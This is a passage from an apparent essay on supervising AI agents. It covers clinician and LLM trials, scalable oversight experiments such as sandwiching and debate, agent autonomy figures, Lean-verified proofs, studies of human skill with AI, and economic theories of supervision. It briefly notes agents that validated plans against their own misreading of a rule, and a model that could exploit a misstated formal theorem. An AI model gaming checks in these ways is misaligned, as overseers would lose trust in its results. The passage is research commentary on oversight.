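Trials published in 2025 found larger gains. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues had 92 physicians decide how to manage patients, which involves weighing risks and preferences as well as naming a disease. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without and took about two minutes longer per case. They did about as well as GPT-4 alone. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested a more structured method, in which the clinician and the model assessed the case independently and the model then summarized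 where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85% when they saw the model's opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The model alone scored 90%, but with 70 clinicians the trial could not establish that the model was better alone than working with a clinician.

Better-designed collaboration brought doctors up to roughly the model's level, which benefits their patients, but not past it. Whether the doctor or the model gave an opinion first made no clear difference. This slightly weakens the case for having people record their own view first, although the trial measured overall accuracy, and the main purpose of recording a view first is to catch the model's errors.

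Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten qualifying peer-reviewed studies available by June 2025. In the two that reported combined scores for diagnosis and management, clinicians with a model scored 4.9 percentage points higher on average than those without. A further study would be likely to find anything from 32 points worse to 41 points better, so the average is a poor guide to the effect in a particular hospital. Three studies found no overall time savings. Models improved the quality of documentation, but about 26–36% of the documents still had factual errors. In studies that also tested the model alone, adding a clinician did not always improve on its performance.

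A model that scores 90% "alone" on written cases is relying on the person who examined the patient, decided which symptoms were worth recording and ordered the tests, so the score overstates what the model can do by itself. In a clinic, the doctor may contribute mostly before there is a case to read, much as an operator may contribute before an agent starts.

### Supervising a model that knows more

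Researchers in scalable oversight study a harder version of the problem, in which the supervisor is less capable than the model at the task. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) reports an early "sandwiching" experiment, so called because the model's ability lies between that of the participants and that of experts. The participants try to get good answers from the model without expert help, and the researchers then compare those answers with what experts consider correct.

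In one study, participants answered difficult exam questions, and questions about long stories they had too little time to read, while chatting with a model they knew to be unreliable. They did considerably better than they did alone, and better than the model alone, though not as well as experts. This complementarity, achieved with a very simple method, raised hopes that people could supervise models more capable than themselves.

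Later results are less encouraging. *Confirmation bias* tested simple methods of this kind with people who knew that the model was usually but not always right. The methods brought no advantage overall, although showing arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong. In a second study, people who researched the questions online became more confident in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong.

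The paper also reanalyzed data from earlier, more optimistic work and concluded that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models learn more. A method can therefore appear to let people supervise a stronger model when it only combines their knowledge with that of a model about as strong as they are.

Debate is meant to avoid this problem by having models expose each other's errors. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a model argue for opposite answers to a question about a story. The human judges could not read the story, but they could see which of the debaters' quotations came from it. They chose the correct answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help.

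Those verified quotations gave the judges solid evidence, but a disputed modeling choice often has no equivalent. A good quotation can also supply the information that judges lack when a text is hidden from them, whereas an operator who doesn't know enough statistics to understand label leakage lacks skill and may not follow either side's argument. The experiments also use questions with known answers, because otherwise nobody could score them. They therefore provide little evidence about work that even experts can't readily judge, which is where people would most need the methods.

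### How much help OpenAI's agents still need

Research inside AI companies provides a test with current models and real work. The unaided completion rates that OpenAI published in November 2026 exclude what its agents achieve with human help. In its September data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved a human intervention, so agents completed more than twice as many of those tasks in total as they did unaided.

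Some interventions may have been unnecessary. A researcher may step in because an agent is slow, or point out something it was about to find. OpenAI didn't rerun the same tasks without the person, so the effect of supervision could be much smaller than a doubling.

By the automators' break-even condition, OpenAI's agents still fail often enough at every task the company listed for a skilled operator to improve the result. A less skilled operator, who repairs 20% of failures and spoils 5% of successes, breaks even when the agents fail 20% of the time. This operator would already add almost nothing to monitoring training runs, where agents succeed 79% of the time, but would help considerably with writing the code that serves models to users, where they succeed 25% of the time.

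Completion rates also leave out the choice of task. OpenAI said in September that people still set research priorities, judge results and decide what to deploy. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November the company still considered humans central to AI development. Its own researchers are less sure how long that will last. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that those interviewed criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". The researchers sampled ideas from the development of GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that researchers would continue to have better ideas than the agents.

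An outside test supports the complaint about judgment. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* gave frontier agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and concluded that they cannot yet do this kind of work. Two papers are a small sample, but unlike in many tests, the agents could not have seen the answers and had no automatic score to show when they were getting closer.

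Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the figure. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. That decision was the engineer's only contribution, and how much it adds depends on whether the engineer knows something that Claude's tests didn't cover, such as who else relies on the pipeline.

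### Mathematics with and without a guide

Models now solve mathematics problems that the experts who might supervise them had failed to solve. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of results from an internal model on October 6, 2026. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting papers into 372 groups. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all of the results came from a single agent and a single prompt, so nobody planned those proofs, split them into parts or corrected them along the way.

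The model produced publishable results on about 9% of the problems. Guidance from a mathematician might have raised that share, but the release doesn't compare guided and unguided attempts. It does show that a strong model can produce new mathematics without expert guidance during the work.

Checking afterward still mattered. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. According to The Rundown AI, the company also revised 14 others that day and made further corrections later in the month. Three out of 722 is a very low rate, but it includes only errors found by then.

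A person did guide the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, directed Claude's approach and released the proof in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Either side can cite this case as support. An expert chose the direction on a problem far harder than most of those in OpenAI's release, but by the end he could no longer keep up with the model. We can't tell from one success whether Claude would have found the proof without him, or how long it would have taken.

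The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics, so no one had to trust Alpöge's reading of it. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. Lean's community certified the proof the day after its release.

### What a proof checker can't check

A proof in Lean has to derive every step from axioms, definitions and earlier results according to fixed rules. A small program, the kernel, checks every step against those rules in the same way, regardless of how the proof was found or how persuasive it sounds. Lapses in attention and fluent writing make human review unreliable, but they don't affect the kernel's check for invalid steps. A sign error like the one in OpenAI's manuscripts could not pass as a valid step.

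The kernel checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what people intended. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone writing this in Lean forgets "positive" and allows zero, the statement becomes false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A model could then submit a one-line disproof of that statement, and the kernel would correctly accept it.

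An agent that writes both the statement and the proof can therefore repeat the mistake of the scheduling agents that misread a rule and then tested their plans against the misreading. As in that case, somebody who understands the problem has to read the statement, the definitions it uses and any extra assumptions. For a well-known conjecture, these are far shorter than the proof, and mathematicians have often agreed on the formal version before anyone proves it. If the result is new, the model may have introduced its own definitions, and reading them can take expertise.

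A checker also can't determine whether a theorem is new or interesting, or whether anyone can learn from its proof. A proof can be flawless even if the manuscript's citations, explanations and presentation have serious faults. OpenAI says it will improve all three in future papers, and it consulted an independent advisory group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study about how to release its results.

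Outside mathematics, stating what to prove is usually the hard part. Engineers can prove that a program never reads memory it shouldn't because they can define that property precisely, but nobody has a formal definition of a useful attrition prototype. An operator could have an agent prove that its code never passes the labeling columns to the model, which would rule out one form of leakage, but only an operator who already knew about leakage would think to ask for that proof.

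## Whether supervising is a different skill from doing the work

An operator who wants proof that an agent's code avoids label leakage has to know that leakage exists. The operator might have learned this by studying statistics, or by building models by hand and running into the problem. Another operator might never have heard of leakage but still uncover it by asking the agent good questions. Skill as an operator could therefore come from domain expertise, practice in doing the work, or a general ability to direct others. A senior analyst usually has all three, so it is hard to tell which one matters.

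| If good supervision comes mainly from | researchers should find that |
|---|---|
| Domain expertise | The same person supervises well in a familiar subject and badly in an unfamiliar one, even without ever having produced such work by hand |
| Practice in execution | People who know the subject but have never done the work miss errors, and practiced people get worse after they stop |
| A general ability to direct others | The same people do best in every subject, with human assistants as well as agents, even after allowing for how well they do the task alone |

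In Anthropic's coding sessions, expertise in the task predicted success much better than occupation did, which suggests that domain expertise matters more than practice in writing code. But an accountant who knows the reconciliation rules has probably reconciled accounts by hand for years, so she has plenty of practice in her own field's work even if she has none in programming.

### One score for working alone, another for working with AI

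Christoph Riedl and Ben Weidmann tried to measure the ability directly in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*. Their data cover 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine more while chatting with a randomly assigned model, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

People got different questions, so a high score could mean an able person or an easy set. Riedl and Weidmann therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty together. The chance of a correct answer is

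1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

Riedl and Weidmann estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI. On their scale, someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right, and someone one unit more able has a 73% chance. The model with two abilities was clearly better than a model with one at predicting answers the researchers had held back, which would not have happened if the same ability lay behind both kinds of work.

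The correlation between solo ability and ability with AI was 0.34 across all participants. But three questions are a poor test of solo ability, and among people who had answered six, the correlation was 0.64. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth. It implies that solo ability accounts for about 41% of the variation in ability with AI (0.64²), leaving about 59% to other factors. At the top of that group's uncertainty range, a correlation of 0.79, other factors would still account for 38%.

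Solo ability also mattered less when people could consult a model. A one-unit advantage in solo ability shrank to 0.46 units with AI. For example, if two people working alone had a 73% and a 50% chance of success, the stronger person would have about a 61% chance with AI on a task where the other had 50%.

Skill at working with AI, apart from skill at the task itself, made the most difference on questions that the model tended to get right by itself. This is the opposite of what one would expect if that skill consisted mainly of catching the model's mistakes. People who did well with AI on questions the model could solve also did well on those it couldn't (a correlation of 0.80), so one skill may cover both. But on this test, much of that skill seems to consist of prompting the model well and knowing when to accept its answer.

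Riedl and Weidmann also applied their method to an older experiment with 1,621 people. Some worked alone, while others saw an AI's recommendation and explanation but couldn't reply to it. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. People also varied almost as much in how readily they deferred to the AI as in their own judgment. Someone who accepts every answer will look skilled with a model that is right 95% of the time and unskilled with one that is right 40% of the time. A test of operators may therefore measure little more than their trust in the AI unless it includes plenty of wrong outputs.

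### Knowing what the agent doesn't know

Riedl and Weidmann think the separate ability depends partly on theory of mind, the capacity to work out what someone else knows and intends. With an agent, this mostly means noticing what information it has no access to. For example, an operator who asks for last quarter's sales assumes the agent has the start date of the company's financial year, while one who notices that the agent may lack it gives the quarter's dates in the request.

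The researchers had language models rate people's messages for signs that the writer was considering what the AI knew. As a check, human raters scored 120 of the conversations, and the two sets of ratings agreed moderately. People with higher ratings did better when working with AI, but not clearly better when working alone.

The link is real but small. The difference between the two effects is 0.65, with an interval that barely excludes zero (0.02 to 1.26). The ratings correlate at 0.22 with the part of ability with AI that is unrelated to solo ability, so they account for about 5% of its variation. I would put more weight on a comparison within individuals, which found that the same person got better responses from the model on questions where their messages showed more of this perspective-taking than usual. Intelligence and long experience with chatbots don't change from one question to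 the next, so they can't explain this difference.

The ratings of perspective-taking come from the messages, however, and a clear message gets a better response whether or not its writer was thinking about the AI's knowledge. Riedl and Weidmann adjusted for length, editing, readability and spelling, but still say they can't establish that perspective-taking is the cause. Answering multiple-choice questions is also very different from supervising an agent, because participants didn't have to split up a project or read thousands of words of output.

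### Leading people and leading agents

If directing others is a general ability, people who lead human teams well should also lead AI agents well. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) tested this with 249 people. Each led six teams of three human followers and six teams of three GPT-4o agents, and about half led the agents first. The researchers repeatedly assigned human followers to leaders at random, so that no leader could look good merely by getting one strong team.

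Every team had a puzzle, such as naming the species of a strange fish and the virus infecting it. Each member had some clues that nobody else could see. Some clues ruled out an answer ("no yellow spotted scales", so not the Yellowfish), and others were irrelevant. Followers could talk only to the leader, who had to collect and combine the clues and say how likely each of five answers was.

A leader one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, compared with 10% for a leader one standard deviation below average. Leaders' scores with people and with agents correlated at 0.67. Each score came from a handful of puzzles, so luck made the two scores look less alike than the underlying abilities. Correcting for this raised the estimated correlation to 0.81.

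Part of that correlation comes from being good at puzzles. After the researchers controlled for a leader's typing speed, fluid intelligence and success at solving similar puzzles alone, the corrected correlation was still 0.69. With both kinds of team, good leaders asked more questions and had more back-and-forth, but didn't write more words. Leaders who expressed more positive emotion tended to do better at leading people, but the link was less clear for leading agents.

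This is good evidence that some of what makes a person an effective team leader carries over to agents. It doesn't show that a leader can do without skill at the task itself. The best single predictor of a leader's total contribution was how well that person solved the same type of puzzle alone. The adjustment for that skill relies on only three solo puzzles, so the 0.69 probably still partly reflects puzzle-solving ability.

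More importantly for this question, the agents only held information and passed it on when asked, so they produced no work for the leader to check. Someone could get a top score without ever noticing a mistake, and could then approve a leaky attrition notebook.

### What experienced developers do differently

In 2025, Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied experience in ordinary work, using data on 86,665 developers in 1,000 organizations from the code editor Cursor, which had released an agent in November 2024. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* summarizes his study.

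Developers with an extra 6.6 years of experience (one standard deviation) accepted the agent's code about 6% more often relative to the average, so if the average acceptance rate were 50%, theirs would be 53%. They were also 1.6 percentage points more likely to send a planning message before any code was written, and developers who planned first had higher acceptance rates in general. With autocomplete, an older feature that suggests code while a developer types, less experienced developers accepted more.

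A developer using autocomplete has already decided what to do before starting to type, whereas an agent needs someone to tell it what the job is. If experience helps people specify work, it should help with agents but not with autocomplete, which is the pattern Sarkar found.

Acceptance rates don't measure correctness, though. In *The productivity impact of coding agents*, an article for Cursor, Schulz notes that acceptance depends on how well the code matches what the user wanted and how readily that user applies generated code. Experienced developers may direct the agent better, feel more confident about judging its code, or have better-defined tasks. Designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, but few people would conclude from this that designers judge code better.

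Sarkar also found that companies merged 39% more pull requests after the agent became the default, with no significant change in how many they later reverted. This makes widespread carelessness less likely, but this analysis compares 24 organizations with eight others and doesn't separate experienced developers from beginners.

This result doesn't separate the three candidate explanations. The link between experience and acceptance remained after adjustment for role, sector and seniority, which is weak evidence that it does not come from having managed people. But 6.6 more years in software bring both knowledge of the subject and practice in writing code.

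Practice with agents may matter as well. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), engineers in industry, many of them new to agents, worked on tasks with and without an agent over two days. Their results with the agent were generally worse. By the second day the gap had narrowed for code quality and readability but mostly remained for whether the code did what it should. Work with the agent matched or beat unaided work on both days for only one task, a repetitive one that the engineers could specify exactly. Two days is too short to show how much the engineers would eventually have improved, but the results suggest that skilled engineers aren't immediately skilled at operating agents.

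### What a critic has to know

An expert reviewer normally has both knowledge of what a task requires and a sense of what kinds of mistake to look for. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, separated the two in an experiment on training agents. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, acted as the critic, reviewing every step that smaller models took while serving simulated customers of an airline and a shop. It explained each mistake and supplied a better action. The researchers then trained the smaller models on these critiques.

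Some critics got detailed instructions about the mistakes to look for, such as changing the wrong order or skipping a check that company policy requires. Some got information about the task that the smaller models never saw, including the customer's full situation and the criteria for success. The table shows the average success rate of three small models after training.

| What the critic had | Success after training |
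|---|---|
| Neither | 44.5% |
| Detailed instructions only | 45.5% |
| Task information only | 50.3% |
| Both | 53.0% |

Instructions on how to review alone added about one point, while knowledge of the task's requirements added almost six. The instructions helped more when the critic also had the task information, at least for the two weaker models.

This is weak evidence about people, because the task information also included the correct actions. The critic was close to grading with an answer key, and an operator who had one wouldn't need the agent. Another result from the same experiment seems more relevant to me. When Gemma 4 31B criticized its own attempts with the extra information and then trained on those critiques, its success rate rose from 65.1% to 69.4%. The critic and the agent were the same model, so the critic can't have been better at execution. Having more information about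 what was wanted was enough to make its criticism useful.

A client who knows her business but can't program is in a somewhat similar position. She can see that the schedule leaves out three orders, but not that the agent tested its code against its own misreading, unless that shows in the result.

### Whether the skill survives without practice

All of this concerns people today, and most current experts learned by doing the work. Bainbridge feared that once people only watched, experts might forget what they knew and beginners might never learn it.

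Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested the second. They had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar Python library and randomly chose which of them could use an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterward, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand, and the gap was widest on debugging. The assistant saved about two minutes, which could be due to chance. Anthropic explains that the quiz focused on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts because these matter most for overseeing AI-written code.

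This trial comes closer than most to measuring the loss of supervision skill, although it measured the effect of only one session, and a 17-point gap on a quiz may not mean an equal gap in the errors people catch at work. But the participants were practicing developers, so general programming experience didn't protect them from learning less about this library.

The best-known evidence on the loss of existing skill comes from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centers that introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. The researchers looked only at procedures in which doctors worked without the software. In these procedures, 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, 28.4% of the time in the three months before the software arrived and 22.4% of the time in the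 three months after (a drop of 6.0 points, with an interval from 1.6 to 10.5). They found adenomas in 145 of the 648 later procedures, compared with about 184 expected at the old rate.

If the software caused this, the number of missed growths is worrying. But the study wasn't randomized, and the patients or the season may have differed between the two periods. Doctors may also have kept the software for patients who seemed more likely to have growths. The review found no other study that directly showed clinicians losing a skill after using AI.

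When operators lose skill, as when they lose attention, the loss can cancel out improvements in the model. If an operator who used to catch 80% of errors now catches 60%, twice as many get through, and the model's error rate has to halve to make up for it. Automators would reply that models are improving faster than people lose their skills, and they may well be correct about tasks with a clear right answer.

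Other studies find that people who rely on AI later do worse without it, but they don't establish which causes which. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles went on to solve 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. People who were already struggling may have been more likely to ask. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and found that signs of AI-reliant practice were associated with slower skill growth, except among users linked to the rosters of elite contests. Contests that ban AI may select people who use it to practice more rather than less.

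### Learning with AI and keeping the skill

Whether AI harms learning depends heavily on what it does for the learner. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) collects trials that found harm and trials that did not. In the best-known trial, Bastani and colleagues gave about a thousand high school students an ordinary GPT-4 tutor, a version that offered hints instead of solutions, or no AI. The ordinary tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. The hints version raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss on the exam.

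Some trials found gains that lasted after people stopped using the AI. Contractor and Reyes tested 211 people under supervision and found that access to an assistant raised their unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of that gain remained a week later. People who asked the assistant for explanations did best, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains. Shen and Tamkin found a similar pattern among developers. According to ITPro, some of the developers who kept their understanding generated code and then worked out how it functioned, while others asked for explanations along with the code. Both groups took longer. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* reports that people who delegated everything saved some time but learned less of the library.

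Asking the assistant for explanations may help people learn, but these two studies don't establish that it does, because participants chose how to use the assistant and the curious ones would probably have learned more anyway. As Fan points out, researchers have randomized what the AI offers but never whether the user or the AI does the thinking.

Reversing the usual roles, so that the person does the work and the AI supervises, looks promising. In a trial of 968 people by Kumar and colleagues, which Fan also describes, participants practiced responding to others with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a very large effect. In medicine, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reviewed the records of six endoscopists and found that those who had first trained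 with detection software later did better on measures of quality than those who had trained conventionally. With only six doctors, one gifted trainee could account for the difference, but software that points out growths probably does teach some trainees to recognize them.

Operators could also learn to supervise through practice, provided they find out when they were wrong. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that experiments on people and AI underestimate what they can do together because they neglect this kind of learning. People make much better decisions when they see the correct answer after each case. At work, an operator who approves a flawed analysis may never find out about the flaw. The planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues propose as a test of oversight could also train operators, if someone tells them afterward which errors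 they missed.

### Operators who have never done the work

There is fairly good evidence that the asking and explaining involved in supervision take a distinct skill. People's ability to work with AI is only partly the same as their ability to work alone, and people who are good at drawing information out of a team are also good at drawing it out of AI agents. There is little sign that checking takes a skill separate from knowing the subject. The leadership study didn't test checking, and the separate ability Riedl and Weidmann measured was most useful where the model was already likely to be right.

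No one has shown that people can learn to check work they have never done. The accountants and designers who get good code from agents skipped learning to program, but they learned their own fields the usual way. Ma and colleagues had people edit a plan and criticize a notebook without AI, which comes close to a pure test of checking, but the participants were already professionals.

Trainees might also learn to catch errors by reviewing work instead of doing it. A trainee who reviewed twenty notebooks, ten of them with leakage, and learned after each one whether it leaked might recognize the problem faster than someone who built twenty models by hand. Or she might recognize only the ten forms of it she had seen. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign trainees to do the work by hand, review agents' work with feedback, or review it without feedback, and then count the errors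 each group caught months later in an unfamiliar kind of analysis. I don't know what they would find. In the meantime, an employer training new operators has more reason to have them attempt the work first and let an agent criticize it than to start them on approving an agent's work.

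## Who gains when supervision is the scarce part of knowledge work

An employer that has trainees do work an agent could finish in minutes spends money now to have capable supervisors later. Whether that is a good investment depends on how much supervision will be worth and who gets the money that agents save.

### When ten hours of work become four

Suppose a market analysis takes eight hours of execution and two of supervision. A model cuts execution to one hour, but supervision rises to three because the operator has to check work she didn't do. The job now takes four hours instead of ten, so people produce 2.5 times as much per hour. Supervision goes from a fifth of the work to three-quarters.

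If the price falls in proportion to the hours, clients pay 40% of what they used to and will probably order more. The elasticity of demand measures how much more. It is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. With a constant elasticity ε, clients order 2.5^ε times as many analyses as before, and the total hours of work for each analysis they used to buy are

4 × 2.5^ε

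| | Analyses sold | Execution hours | Supervision hours | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 1 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Elasticity 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Elasticity 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Elasticity 1.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 11.9 | 15.8 |

Total hours fall when the elasticity is below 1 and rise when it is above 1. Supervision hours more than double even in the worst of these cases, while the hours people spend on execution shrink unless the elasticity is above about 2.3. Someone who can only execute may therefore lose work in a growing occupation.

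Both outcomes are realistic. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, from the economics newsletter aleximas, describes a hypothetical firm with ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each can now make ten, and customers want no more calculators than before, the firm needs only one worker. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, gives the contrasting example of bank tellers. After cash machines spread, banks reorganized the tellers' job and demand grew at the same time. In software, downloads have not kept up with the extra releases, which suggests demand for some programs is not very elastic.

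### Who gets the saving

The table assumes that clients get the whole saving. If everyone earns $50 an hour, the labor cost of the analysis falls from $500 to $200, and somebody gets the $300 difference. The table below shows the extreme cases, excluding the cost of running the model.

| | Supervisor's hourly pay | Model provider's fee | Client pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many supervisors, many competing models | $50 | Near zero | $200 |
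| Few supervisors, many competing models | $150 | Near zero | $500 |
| Many supervisors, one usable model | $50 | $300 | $500 |

In the last two cases the price doesn't fall, so clients have no reason to order more. Total hours then drop from ten to four, no matter how elastic demand is.

The supervisor does the same work in all three cases, and no analysis is finished without her. Her pay differs because the number of people who could replace her differs. Autor and Thompson (2024), in *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?*, compare crossing guards, whose median earnings in the United States were $36,370 a year, with air traffic controllers, who earned $137,380. Both prevent fatal collisions, but most adults could quickly learn to be a crossing guard. Similarly, an employer may require a person to approve everything an agent does and still pay that person badly if nearly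 anyone can do the job.

The price of computing also limits what a supervisor can charge. Fortune (2026) describes a Yale paper arguing that, once AI can do everything people can, a skill is worth the cost of the computing needed to replicate it. If a second model can check the analysis equally well for $60, an operator who only checks can't earn $450 for her three hours.

### Which tasks the model takes

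Economists have several theories about who benefits when machines take over part of a job. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) assume that each worker in an occupation has to do every task that isn't automated. If automation removes the easy tasks, the rest of the job demands more expertise. Fewer people qualify, so pay rises and employment falls. If it removes the hard tasks, more people qualify, so employment rises and pay falls.

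They tested this on 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. They compared job descriptions written four decades apart to find out which tasks had disappeared. They judged how much expertise each task required from its wording, since rare words specific to one field usually indicate specialized knowledge. Computers took over routine work in the following two occupations, with opposite results.

| | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
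|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, while inventory clerks lost tasks such as computing prices and kept the counting and stocking. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that accounting jobs may also have fallen because clients needed only so much accounting, which would be the inelastic case in the first table. But the same pattern held across occupations generally, which makes it less likely that these two cases are a coincidence.

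An operator with the title of supervisor could resemble either clerk, and the theory doesn't predict which. An engineer who hands over routine code and keeps the design work is like the accounting clerk. A person who approves permission prompts while an agent makes the difficult decisions is closer to the inventory clerk, and has the leftover job that Bainbridge described.

### When every task has to succeed

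In May 2026 Dario Amodei suggested that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) sets out conditions under which the work left to people becomes more valuable. In its model, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, the value of the output is the product of the quality of every task, so one badly done task ruins the whole output.

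Imagine a job with five tasks and a ten-hour day. Two hours on a task give it a quality of 1, and quality rises in proportion to time. The worker's output is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. Now a machine takes over one task and does it at a quality of only 0.8. The worker has 2.5 hours for each of the other four tasks, which raises their quality to 1.25, and output becomes

0.8 × 1.25⁴ ≈ 1.95

Output nearly doubles even though the machine does its task worse than the person did. Any machine quality above about 0.41 would have raised output. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise when part of their job is automated, and that forecasts that just add up the tasks AI can do will overstate job losses.

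In the model, however, a worker spends no time on a task once a machine has taken it over, whereas agents need supervision. If checking the machine's task took the full two hours, the other tasks would get no extra attention and output would fall to 0.8. The benefit therefore depends on checking being quick. The model also lets quality rise indefinitely with time, which can't happen in practice.

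In this model, workers benefit only while some essential task still requires them. According to aleximas, a firm has the most reason to automate the last task left in a job, because only that step saves the whole salary. Pay could rise for years and then drop suddenly. Gans likewise says the effect on wages is harder to predict once full automation becomes credible.

Junior staff may never get that period of rising pay. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026), firms can redraw jobs after automation, and a top job can survive while the less expert role that used to include the automated task disappears. For example, automating data cleaning may help a senior analyst who no longer has to do it, but eliminate the job of a junior analyst who did nothing else.

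### When checking is the bottleneck

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, center their theory on supervision by comparing the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing gets cheaper, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on limited human time and experience. As the gap between these costs widens, agents can do more work that is too expensive to check. Value then shifts from producing work to vouching for it. This benefits people who can verify results, own reliable data to check them against, or are willing to insure clients against errors.

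When a computer can measure whether a task succeeded, pay for that task falls toward the cost of the computing, and people earn almost nothing from it, however much training it once required.

The danger lies in work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A firm can profit from selling such work unchecked if other people bear the cost of the mistakes. In the earlier seven-hour example, a missed error that wasted 100 hours justified nearly three hours of review. If the client loses 80 of those hours, the firm will stop reviewing after 23 minutes. Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make firms bear the full cost of mistakes.

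They also expect today's experts to end up in a weaker position. Experts who correct an agent create a record of their judgment, which can be used to train the system that replaces them. They call this the "Codifier's Curse".

This theory is the most relevant to supervision and the least tested. It assumes that checking will stay expensive, which the automators would dispute, since a proof checker or a test suite lowers the cost of verification as well as execution. Catalini and colleagues reply that when AI checks AI, the two can share blind spots and produce false confidence. That happens when an agent tests its own reading of a brief, but Anthropic's classifier caught dangerous commands far better than people did. The cost of checking will probably fall quickly for some kinds of error and slowly for others.

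The theories imply different outcomes for each group. Autor and Thompson, like Gans and Goldfarb, write mainly about workers, so the entries for clients and model providers in their columns extend their reasoning.

| | Autor and Thompson | Gans and Goldfarb | Catalini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Fewer and better paid if the model takes easy tasks; the reverse if it takes hard ones | Earn more as long as an essential task needs them | Earn more by verifying and insuring work, until their corrections train a replacement |
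| Juniors | Shut out if easy tasks go, let in if hard ones go | Lose out if the model takes their whole job | Lose the routine work they would have learned from |
| Clients | Pay less, unless scarce experts keep the saving | Get better work, because people have more time for what remains | Get cheap work with hidden errors, unless someone verifies or insures it |
| Model providers | Earn more if few of them compete | Sell sets of tools, because automating one task changes the value of automating others | Earn little from execution alone and more from guaranteeing results |

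*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) describes a more extreme possibility in one version of its model, where a shrinking group of superstar workers earns ever more while automation devalues most people's labor.

### What payrolls show

The best-known study of employment by age, "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", uses payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for US employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen updated their results in August 2026 in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*.

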